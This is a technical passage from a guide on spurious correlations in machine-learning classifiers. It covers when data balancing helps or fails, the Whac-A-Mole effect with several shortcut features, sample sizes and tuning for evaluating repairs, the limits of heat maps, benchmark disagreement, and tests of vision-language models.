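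Balancing works for the following graph. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is small or large, and the top of each image contains red or blue noise.

$$\text{digit shape} \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z \rightarrow \text{noise colour}$$

An unobserved cause $U$ makes the label $Y$ and the spurious feature $Z$ correlated. The shape depends only on $Y$ and the colour only on $Z$, so once balancing makes $Y$ and $Z$ independent, the colour gives no information about the label. In this example of sense (a), balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6% and average accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% on test images without the correlation.

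Balancing fails if the label also affects the colour:

$$\text{digit shape} \leftarrow Y \rightarrow \text{noise colour} \leftarrow Z$$

Here $U$ still links $Y$ and $Z$. For example, a bear's fur depends on both its species and its surroundings. Schrouff and colleagues made the noise one colour when $Y$ and $Z$ were both 0, and another otherwise. If $Y$ and $Z$ are evenly split and balancing makes them independent, the first colour still guarantees that the label is 0, and with the second the label is 1 two-thirds of the time. The colour therefore carries 0.31 bits of information about the label, even though $Z$ carries exactly zero according to the group table.

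The network trained on these balanced data scored 90.3% on similar images. It scored 67.2% on test images without this entanglement, and 0.0% in the worst group. The repair didn't cause a loss in sense (b), but sense (a) failed because the measure was zero while worst-group accuracy was also zero. Measuring the colour itself instead of $Z$ would have revealed the problem.

Balancing can also undermine another remedy. In tasks where the input causes the label, such as predicting from a review's text whether readers will find it helpful, the graph is

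$$\text{content of the text} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z \rightarrow \text{marker words}$$

Suppose readers call a review helpful either because it is well written or because they are generous, and $Z$ marks the reviews with generous readers. In the original data, a review's quality is independent of $Z$, but among the reviews rated helpful, those with generous readers are less often well written. If we balance the data so that both kinds of reader rate equally many reviews helpful, the reviews with generous readers are less often well written overall, so balancing has created a link between $Z$ and the content.

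Balancing the data can lower accuracy if we also penalize predictions that vary with $Z$. The penalty mostly suppresses the marker words when we train on the original data, but on the balanced data it also suppresses useful information about quality. In experiments on Amazon reviews with artificial marker words, Schrouff and colleagues found that combining balancing with the penalty gave lower accuracy than the penalty alone, at similar penalty strengths.

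They also say that balancing alone lowers accuracy on this task, because accuracy was 57.4%, against 65.8% with only the classes balanced, but those figures come from different test distributions. On the same test data, which lacked the correlation, balancing raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 58.3% and worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%. Balancing loses accuracy relative to what the penalty could have achieved, not relative to ordinary training on balanced classes.

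### Several spurious features at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate spurious feature, but photographs usually have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study images with more than one (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023). The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car against an urban or country background, with an object to its right that is also typical of one setting or the other, such as a stop sign or a cow.

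In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches the car in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 images. The test groups are all the same size.

Li and colleagues subsampled the training set using labels for the background, for the object, or for both. The first column of the table gives average accuracy, with each group weighted by its frequency in the training set. The other columns give accuracy on groups with mismatches, calculated from the published gaps and averaged over the two kinds of car.

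| Training | Weighted average | Wrong background only | Wrong object only | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Backgrounds balanced | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Objects balanced | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both balanced | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 30 points on cars with the wrong object, and balancing the objects lowered it by 49 points on cars with the wrong background. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Balancing both avoids the problem but leaves only about 80 images, which probably explains most of the fall in average accuracy.

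The lowest figure in each row still rose, even when only one feature was balanced. Alavi explains why with a simple linear model. The model adds the logarithm of each feature's odds of being right (its log-odds) to a score if the feature points to the correct label, and subtracts it otherwise. The classifier is correct if the score is above zero. Suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.20, and the background and object are each right 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.94 for each.

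| Group | Ordinary training | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object only | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both wrong | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.69 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 | 2.20 |

The last digits differ slightly because of rounding. With ordinary training, the correct background cancels out the wrong object. Randomising the background removes this effect, so the classifier starts to misclassify cars with the wrong object. For cars with both the wrong background and the wrong object, it removes a source of error. Alavi proves that, in this model, randomising another spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

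The model also predicts that the two groups in the table will do equally well after the background is randomised. In Li and colleagues' experiment, they did about equally well, at 56.2% and 56.8%.

To test this on photographs, Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second spurious feature. Randomising only the backgrounds lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both backgrounds and watermarks raised it to 98.2%.

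Khani and Liang describe a different mechanism, in which removing one feature makes the model depend more on those that remain. If two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3 in their regression, removing one can raise the other's weight to 1. In their lipstick experiment, removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people wearing only earrings, who were already the worst group. This is a small but direct example of sense (b). The result doesn't contradict Alavi's proof, which assumes that the spurious features are independent of each other within each class.

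Later methods can avoid the Whac-A-Mole problem if someone lists all the spurious features. Li and colleagues' method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, plus a classifier that sets the weight of each layer. On UrbanCars, its weighted average accuracy was 96.7%, and no mismatch lowered accuracy by more than 6 points. Alavi randomised backgrounds and objects exactly and reached 97.3%, with 94.1% in the worst group and no drop above about 2 points.

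Results without such a list are mixed. In Alavi's tests, ShortcutProbe kept every drop within about 3 points without using group labels, but its weighted average was 94.3%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training. JTT, which gives more weight to images that an early network misclassifies, nearly eliminated the drop from a wrong background but increased the drop from a wrong object from 10.1 to 16.4 points. When Alavi used a generative model to edit the images, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, because the edits often failed to change the spurious feature.

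*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a method with 98.2% average and 71.6% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 97.6% and 28.4% for ordinary training. Average accuracy therefore doesn't have to fall when worst-group accuracy rises, but these figures don't show whether any intermediate group lost accuracy.

Spurious features that nobody has listed remain a problem. Alavi added eight artificial marks to photographs of cats and dogs and randomised four of the marks. Accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only some of the other four marks were misleading.

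### Features needed to read the label

In language, a feature can be associated with the label and also help determine it. Gardner et al. (2021) proposed that any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always change what the word implies. On this view, no word should ideally predict the label on its own. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this is the wrong goal.

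His example is a set of short reviews such as "The pizza was not too greasy". The sentiment depends on the adjective and on whether the sentence contains a negation, not on the food. But "pizza" may still predict a positive label if most reviewers like pizza. Rebalancing the reviews so that those about pizza are positive as often as those about sushi removes this correlation without changing any sentence's meaning.

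Making the adjective and the negation uninformative is harder. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common. In the table below, the first two columns show how often each kind of review has no negation, and the other columns show how well each feature predicts the label.

| Positive reviews without negation | Negative reviews without negation | Positive label, given a positive adjective | Positive label, given a negation |
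|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, which is closest to ordinary language, the adjective predicts the label but negation does not. In the second row, critics write "wasn't delicious" instead of "was disgusting", so negation predicts the label and the adjective does not. The last row is the only one where neither predicts the label on its own, and half of its sentences contain a negation. The label still depends on both words, so all the information is synergistic, as in the exclusive-or case.

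Reweighting the first row to match the last would reduce the effective sample size to 36% of the dataset and train the classifier on unnatural English. Deleting negations would be worse, because a classifier that sees only the adjective gets every negated sentence wrong. Negated sentences are the rare group, so worst-group accuracy would fall to 0%. This is the clearest example of sense (b), though Eisenstein's argument is theoretical and he trained no classifiers.

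Eisenstein suggests asking what happens to the label if we change one feature and keep the rest the same. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" rarely changes the sentiment, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" often does. Answering this question takes knowledge of the language, not just counts of words and labels.

Khani and Liang trained a simple toxicity classifier on 500 real comments after replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral token. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some comments are toxic only when aimed at particular groups, so the identity term helps show that they are toxic. But some of the lost accuracy may not matter, because the dataset contains biased labels, such as "toxic" for a plain statement that a user is gay.

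### Which losses can be avoided

More data reduces the losses that come from having too few examples. The gap between Khani and Liang's two models on pairs of digits narrowed as the training set grew, because fewer directions remained unseen. Unlabelled data can also help. They used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more examples, then trained a model without that feature on these and the original examples. In the lipstick task, this recovered most of the lost average accuracy (83.2%, against 83.5% with the earrings feature) and kept worst-group accuracy at 58.7%. On pairs of digits, it recovered all of the lost average accuracy, but accuracy on mismatched pairs fell back from 64.1% to 56.7%. The method helped little with toxic comments, where the deleted words contained part of the information.

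Better pretraining helps when the network is poor at recognising the core feature. Alavi trained a network from scratch on 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial marks as spurious features. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar images and 0% in the worst group. Randomising the marks raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but average accuracy fell by roughly 26 points because the network could classify only about 73% of images correctly from the animals themselves. With a pretrained network on the watermarked Waterbirds, randomising both spurious features lowered the average by only 0.4 points. The tasks differ, but much of the loss with cats and dogs probably came from the lack of pretraining. Schrouff and colleagues also found that pretraining raised the accuracy of a network trained on balanced CelebA data, from 83.9% to 87.4% on average and from 67.4% to 72.6%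 in the worst group.

Removing only some of the spurious information may also be enough. In Alavi's linear model, every group is classified correctly once the core feature outweighs all the remaining spurious features together, so the weakest ones can stay. Randomising spurious features in only half of the training examples prevented about two-thirds of the predicted losses in individual groups, but the classifier still used those features to some extent.

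Training can't remove the loss of accuracy in the fog example, and it may be reasonable to keep the spurious feature in that case. Using the background in fog gives a higher average accuracy whenever more than half of the foggy photographs have the usual background. Someone classifying pictures from cameras at fixed, well-studied sites might be confident that they do, and might accept 80% accuracy on birds in unusual places. A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector can't be as confident about where another hospital's technicians place a metal token.

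The training data can't establish whether a feature will stay reliable. Alavi notes that two causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will still predict the label elsewhere. Judging which feature will stay reliable requires knowledge of how the data arose, or data collected where the classifier will be used.

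## How to check that a mitigation has worked

A spuriousness measure of zero does not show that a repair has worked. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment with coloured noise, balancing brought the measure to zero, but worst-group accuracy was 0%. The only reliable check is to train classifiers on the original and repaired data and compare their worst-group accuracy. Even then, a small test set or badly chosen training settings can hide a real gain or create a false one.

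### Comparing the original and repaired datasets

1. Compute the spuriousness measure for both datasets. Then shuffle the labels at random and compute it again, to see how large a value chance alone produces.
2. Train the same kind of network on both datasets. Try equally many settings for each, and use the same rule to choose between them.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which fix the network's starting point and the order of the images.
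4. Test every network on the same images, and leave those images unaltered. If the repair mixes backgrounds, take none of them from the test set.
5. Report accuracy for every group, because the worst group may change after the repair.
6. If the repair changed the number of images or how they look, train on a control dataset that has the same change but keeps the spurious correlation.

The control matters most for subsampling. Balancing Waterbirds leaves 224 images, so the control would be the same number of random images in the original proportions, or about 163 landbirds on land, 9 landbirds on water, 3 waterbirds on land and 49 waterbirds on water. If worst-group accuracy were 70% with the full dataset, 50% with the control and 85% with the balanced set, then the smaller size would have lowered accuracy by 20 points and balancing would have raised it by 35. Without the control, we would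 see only the net gain of 15 points, and if accuracy had fallen instead, we couldn't tell whether balancing had failed or the dataset had become too small.

The control for background mixing is to paste every bird onto a new background of the same type as its old one. This leaves the same rough edges as mixing does but keeps the correlation between bird and background.

### How many test images it takes

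Suppose the true worst-group accuracy is 89% before a repair and 91% after it. If we test the two networks on separate samples of $n$ images each, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \,(0.89 \times 0.11 + 0.91 \times 0.09)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}530$$

The Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land. With two samples of that size, we would have only about a 22% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy. The smallest difference we could detect 80% of the time is about 4.7 points, and the gaps between successive repairs in Halder and colleagues' Waterbirds results are smaller than that, at about 3 points.

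Testing both networks on the same images helps a lot. Most birds are easy for both networks or hard for both, and these don't affect the comparison. Only the images that exactly one network classifies correctly matter. If these make up a share $d$ of the images and the difference in accuracy is $\delta$, the required number is about

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For a two-point difference, this comes to about 1,170 images if $d$ is 6%. The 642 images in Waterbirds are enough if $d$ is at most about 3.3%.

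For example, suppose that 25 of the 642 images are classified correctly only by the repaired network and 12 only by the original one, so accuracy has risen by 2 points. If the repair made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Comparing just the two accuracies, as if they were independent, would not show that the difference was unusual. Researchers should therefore save the prediction for every test image as well as the totals.

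A reliable comparison needs both enough training runs and enough test images. If worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, detecting a two-point difference 80% of the time takes about 16 runs on each dataset, even with a perfect test set. Adding runs doesn't remove the error from the test set, because every run uses the same images.

Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards when the groups are small, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. UrbanCars has 1,000 test images, 125 in each of eight groups. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90% in every group, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 86% on average. A dataset with more groups can therefore look harder partly because its score is the minimum of more estimates.

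### Choosing the training settings

Researchers usually train a network with several combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, and keep the combination that does best on the validation set. To choose by worst-group accuracy, they need a group label for every validation image. Many methods that train without group labels still need them to choose the settings.

Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight methods against ordinary training on five image datasets. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the three with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and ran each of those with three seeds. All the settings were within the recommended ranges, but on every dataset the worst-group accuracy from the worst settings was at most 30% of that from the best. If the best settings gave 90%, for example,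 the worst would give 27% or less.

Careful tuning also raised the worst-group accuracies that Li and colleagues had reported on UrbanCars, the dataset with two spurious features, by 23% on average and by up to 37%. Poor tuning therefore explained some of these methods' apparent weakness against multiple shortcuts. Tuning also improved ordinary training, as it had in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, and brought it to 80.1% on Waterbirds.

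Choosing settings by average accuracy can undo a mitigation. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, give two reasons. First, if the validation images have the same spurious correlation as the training images, a network that uses the background gets a higher average. Second, as a network learns to rely less on the background, its accuracy on the majority groups can fall for many epochs before it recovers, and early stopping based on the average may end training during that time.

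On Waterbirds, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5% when its settings were chosen by average accuracy, compared with 44.9% for ordinary training. The best settings tried would have reached about 60%. Both methods had an average accuracy of about 97.7%, so choosing by average accuracy had apparently led to settings under which JTT made little difference.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose TAB, a method with no additional settings to choose. It records each training image's loss throughout an ordinary training run, splits each class into two clusters by these losses, and repeats images from the smaller cluster until both are the same size. TAB reached 55.9% on Waterbirds without group labels, 11 points better than ordinary training but well below the 68.5% that group DRO reached with labels.

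Selecting a model by its average validation accuracy can also use group information unintentionally. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* points out in its appendix that the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, unlike the training set, so selecting by the unweighted average favors networks that ignore backgrounds. Someone without group labels would usually have a validation set with the same correlation as the training data. To imitate that situation, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weighted each validation image by its group's share of the training set.

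If group labels are expensive, it makes sense to label the validation images first. Joshi and colleagues found that tuning took about 100 times as much computation for methods that infer groups, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups and then training a new network. They suggest directly measuring how accurately a method infers the groups of labelled validation images, since this accuracy correlated well with final worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, worst-class accuracy is a possible substitute for worst-group accuracy, though LaBonte and colleagues tested it only for choosing the ratio in class balancing.

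Validation accuracy should not be reported as the result. With only 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, the best of 16 equally good settings could by luck appear 4 or 5 points better than it is.

### Testing what the classifier uses

Group accuracies show where a classifier fails but not always why. Waterbirds on land might be harder to classify because the network relies on the background, or because the training set contains few of them. We can distinguish between these explanations by changing one part of the image at a time.

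To test the network on the foreground alone, we put each bird on a plain grey background, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. If worst-group accuracy is high on these images but low on ordinary test images, the network is relying too much on the background. If accuracy is low on both, the network may not have learned to recognise the birds, although the unfamiliar background could also lower accuracy.

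To test the effect of the background alone, we show the classifier scenes without birds. These scenes have no correct label, but a network that ignores backgrounds should label land and water scenes "waterbird" equally often. Scenes that never contained a bird are better for this test than scenes where a bird was cut out and the hole filled in.

The most direct test is to swap the background and keep the bird. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) describes a way to do this for Waterbirds. The method cuts out the bird using its mask, takes another Waterbirds image with the desired type of background, fills in the area where that image's bird was, and pastes the new bird on top. Each swap has a control in which the new background is the usual type for the bird's class.

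The control, a switch to another background of the same type, is necessary because any new background may change the prediction. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested this on versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, using 23,176 composite images that kept each bird's position and size fixed. Swapping land for water changed the margin (the gap between the scores for the two labels) by 1.39 to 1.93 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. A same-type switch therefore had at least half the effect of a land–water swap, and a test without this control would have greatly overstated the models' reliance on background type. The models did still rely on it, since in all 12 comparisons, moving birds onto their usual type of background raised accuracy and moving them off it lowered accuracy.

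Editing can also leave traces. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* erased objects from photographs and asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether the object was there. A model may answer "yes" because of the surroundings or because a shadow of the object remains. Excluding images with such traces lowered the average measured reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228 across 30 models, though it hardly changed their ranking. A placebo edit, such as erasing a similar-sized patch of background, shows how much of an effect comes merely from altering the image. In the paper's smaller test with two models, this edit changed the answers' log-odds by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object.

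### Why heat maps are weaker evidence

Heat maps such as Grad-CAM don't show what the network would have predicted with a different background, which is what we want to know.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested four other kinds of heat map on networks whose behaviour they already knew. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the added feature, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of these predictions changed to the class that had the feature in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

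The heat maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the tag was in the image, but they were unreliable for the blurred background. Some also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. The maps for normal networks had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 with a map that highlighted only the added tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. A map that highlights the background therefore does not prove that the network depends on it.

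Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants who saw heat maps of a network that relied on a spurious feature gave it a median rating of 3 out of 5, even if they had been warned about such features. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies, clearly rejected such a network.

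This study did not include Grad-CAM, which may do somewhat better or worse than the methods it did. But adding or swapping the feature is a more direct test and hardly more work. Heat maps are more useful for suggesting which feature to swap.

### Benchmarks that disagree

In the results of *Change is Hard*, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared those results across datasets and found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds tended to have lower worst-group accuracy on NICO++. Even the Waterbirds and CelebA results agreed only mildly. In their own runs, the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, so the ranking isn't stable even within one dataset.

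They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must fail on it, meaning that accuracy differs considerably between groups.
- It must discriminate between methods, so that they get different worst-group accuracies.
- It must agree with similar benchmarks about which methods are best, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The last criterion requires a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues reject mutual information for this purpose because it ignores how easily a network can learn the background and the bird. Instead they train one network in the ordinary way and another with loss weights inverse to group size, and compare the probabilities the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

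$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation causes much of the task's difficulty. On modified versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose as the background became more strongly correlated with the label and as the birds became noisier, and it fell as the backgrounds became noisier. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that NICO++ is hard mainly for other reasons. Waterbirds and CelebA met all three criteria, MultiNLI failed the last one, and a version of Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet backgrounds dataset failed all three.

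Unlike measures in bits, $K$ captures the availability of features. But it requires group labels and two trained networks, so it can't replace a measure computed before training. It also relies on the assumption that reweighting is a good remedy. If the weights lose their effect in a large network, $K$ will be close to zero even though the network relies heavily on the background.

Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ for a new dataset and using whichever method did best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. On five of eight test datasets, this did at least as well as choosing the method with the highest average across benchmarks. But most of the gains were under 2 points, and on MetaShift the chosen method was 3.6 points worse than the one with the highest average. Detecting a two-point difference takes many images, so these results are only weak support for the approach. Testing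 two or three simple mitigations on the new dataset itself is more reliable, if the dataset has enough labelled minority images.

### From ResNet-50 to other networks

Most results on Waterbirds come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), studied what such networks learn by retraining only the final layer on balanced data. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% after ordinary training, but left it almost unchanged after group DRO, at 90.0% compared with 90.6% before. Across six image and text datasets, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the final layer had been retrained. The methods had mostly improved how the final layer weighted the features, not the features themselves.

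The same step can help show what a repair changed. If we retrain the final layers of the original and repaired networks on the same balanced images and the gap between them disappears, the repair mainly changed how the final layer weights features. In that case, retraining only the final layer would have solved the problem with less compute.

Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a method teaches a network better features. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy with no training on Waterbirds beyond a new final layer. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird, reached 94.0% this way, and fine-tuning on Waterbirds raised that only to 94.3%. A ResNet-50 without pretraining reached about 56%, even after training on Waterbirds and retraining the final layer. Results on Waterbirds therefore shouldn't be expected to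 carry over to images unlike anything in the pretraining data.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks with higher average accuracy had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The relation was almost perfectly linear on Waterbirds and CelebA but weak on chest X-rays. So a better network can help, but its last layer still needs retraining.

### Large vision-language models

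People often use vision-language models without training them on the task, so there is no final layer to correct and no task-specific dataset to repair. We also cannot count groups in the billions of images used for pretraining.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models in this way. The table gives the rank correlation between each of two model properties and accuracy (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

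| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was no higher. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, though it did better in almost as many comparisons as the smaller one. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Groups therefore need to be tested separately, even when a model scores highly on a general benchmark.

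Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover different model designs, which may explain part of the gap.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 questions about images in which a misleading cue suggests the wrong answer. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunny weather. The best of 15 models answered 35.0% of these questions correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing, while the models scored 68% to 85% on ordinary questions. The scores are low partly because all the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes. On new images generated with the same cues, the best model scored 50.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these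 scores are not a guide to current models.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a Qwen model on generated images with misleading cues. Its accuracy on kinds of cue it had not been trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points in one comparison. This result resembles sense (c) of the trade-off and is a reason to include ordinary questions in tests of a mitigation. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues in the prompt raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, with little change on ordinary questions.

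Newer models show similar problems. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time when asked about an object that had been replaced. Of the three Qwen3-VL models, the smallest made this mistake least often.

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a way to look for unsuspected ones. One model captions a set of images, another lists the objects, descriptions and settings in each caption, and a clustering step merges different names for the same thing. The method then looks for links between these items and the response of the model being tested to a given query. It can only find cues that appear in the captions, so it could easily miss a slight blur or the rough edge of a pasted bird.

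### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is near zero, but background swaps change many predictions | The data still link background and label in a way the measure misses, or loss weights have lost their effect | Look for pasting traces; try subsampling or stronger regularisation |
| Worst-group accuracy falls after subsampling, and also in a control of the same size | Too few images | Keep more images, or mix backgrounds instead |
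| Accuracy is high on mixed images but low in every group on unaltered ones | The training images look artificial | Improve the masks, then fine-tune on real images |
| Average accuracy is high, but the worst group is no better than with ordinary training | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Label the validation groups and choose again |
| The gain disappears with other seeds | Chance | Run more seeds and compare predictions image by image |
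| A different group is now the worst | Overcorrection, or a second spurious feature | Use milder weights; test each feature separately |
| Accuracy is low even on plain grey backgrounds | The network doesn't recognise the core feature | Use a better pretrained network or more varied examples |
| Errors don't follow any listed feature | An unlisted spurious feature, or objects that are simply hard to recognise | Search captions and heat maps for candidates, then test them by swapping |
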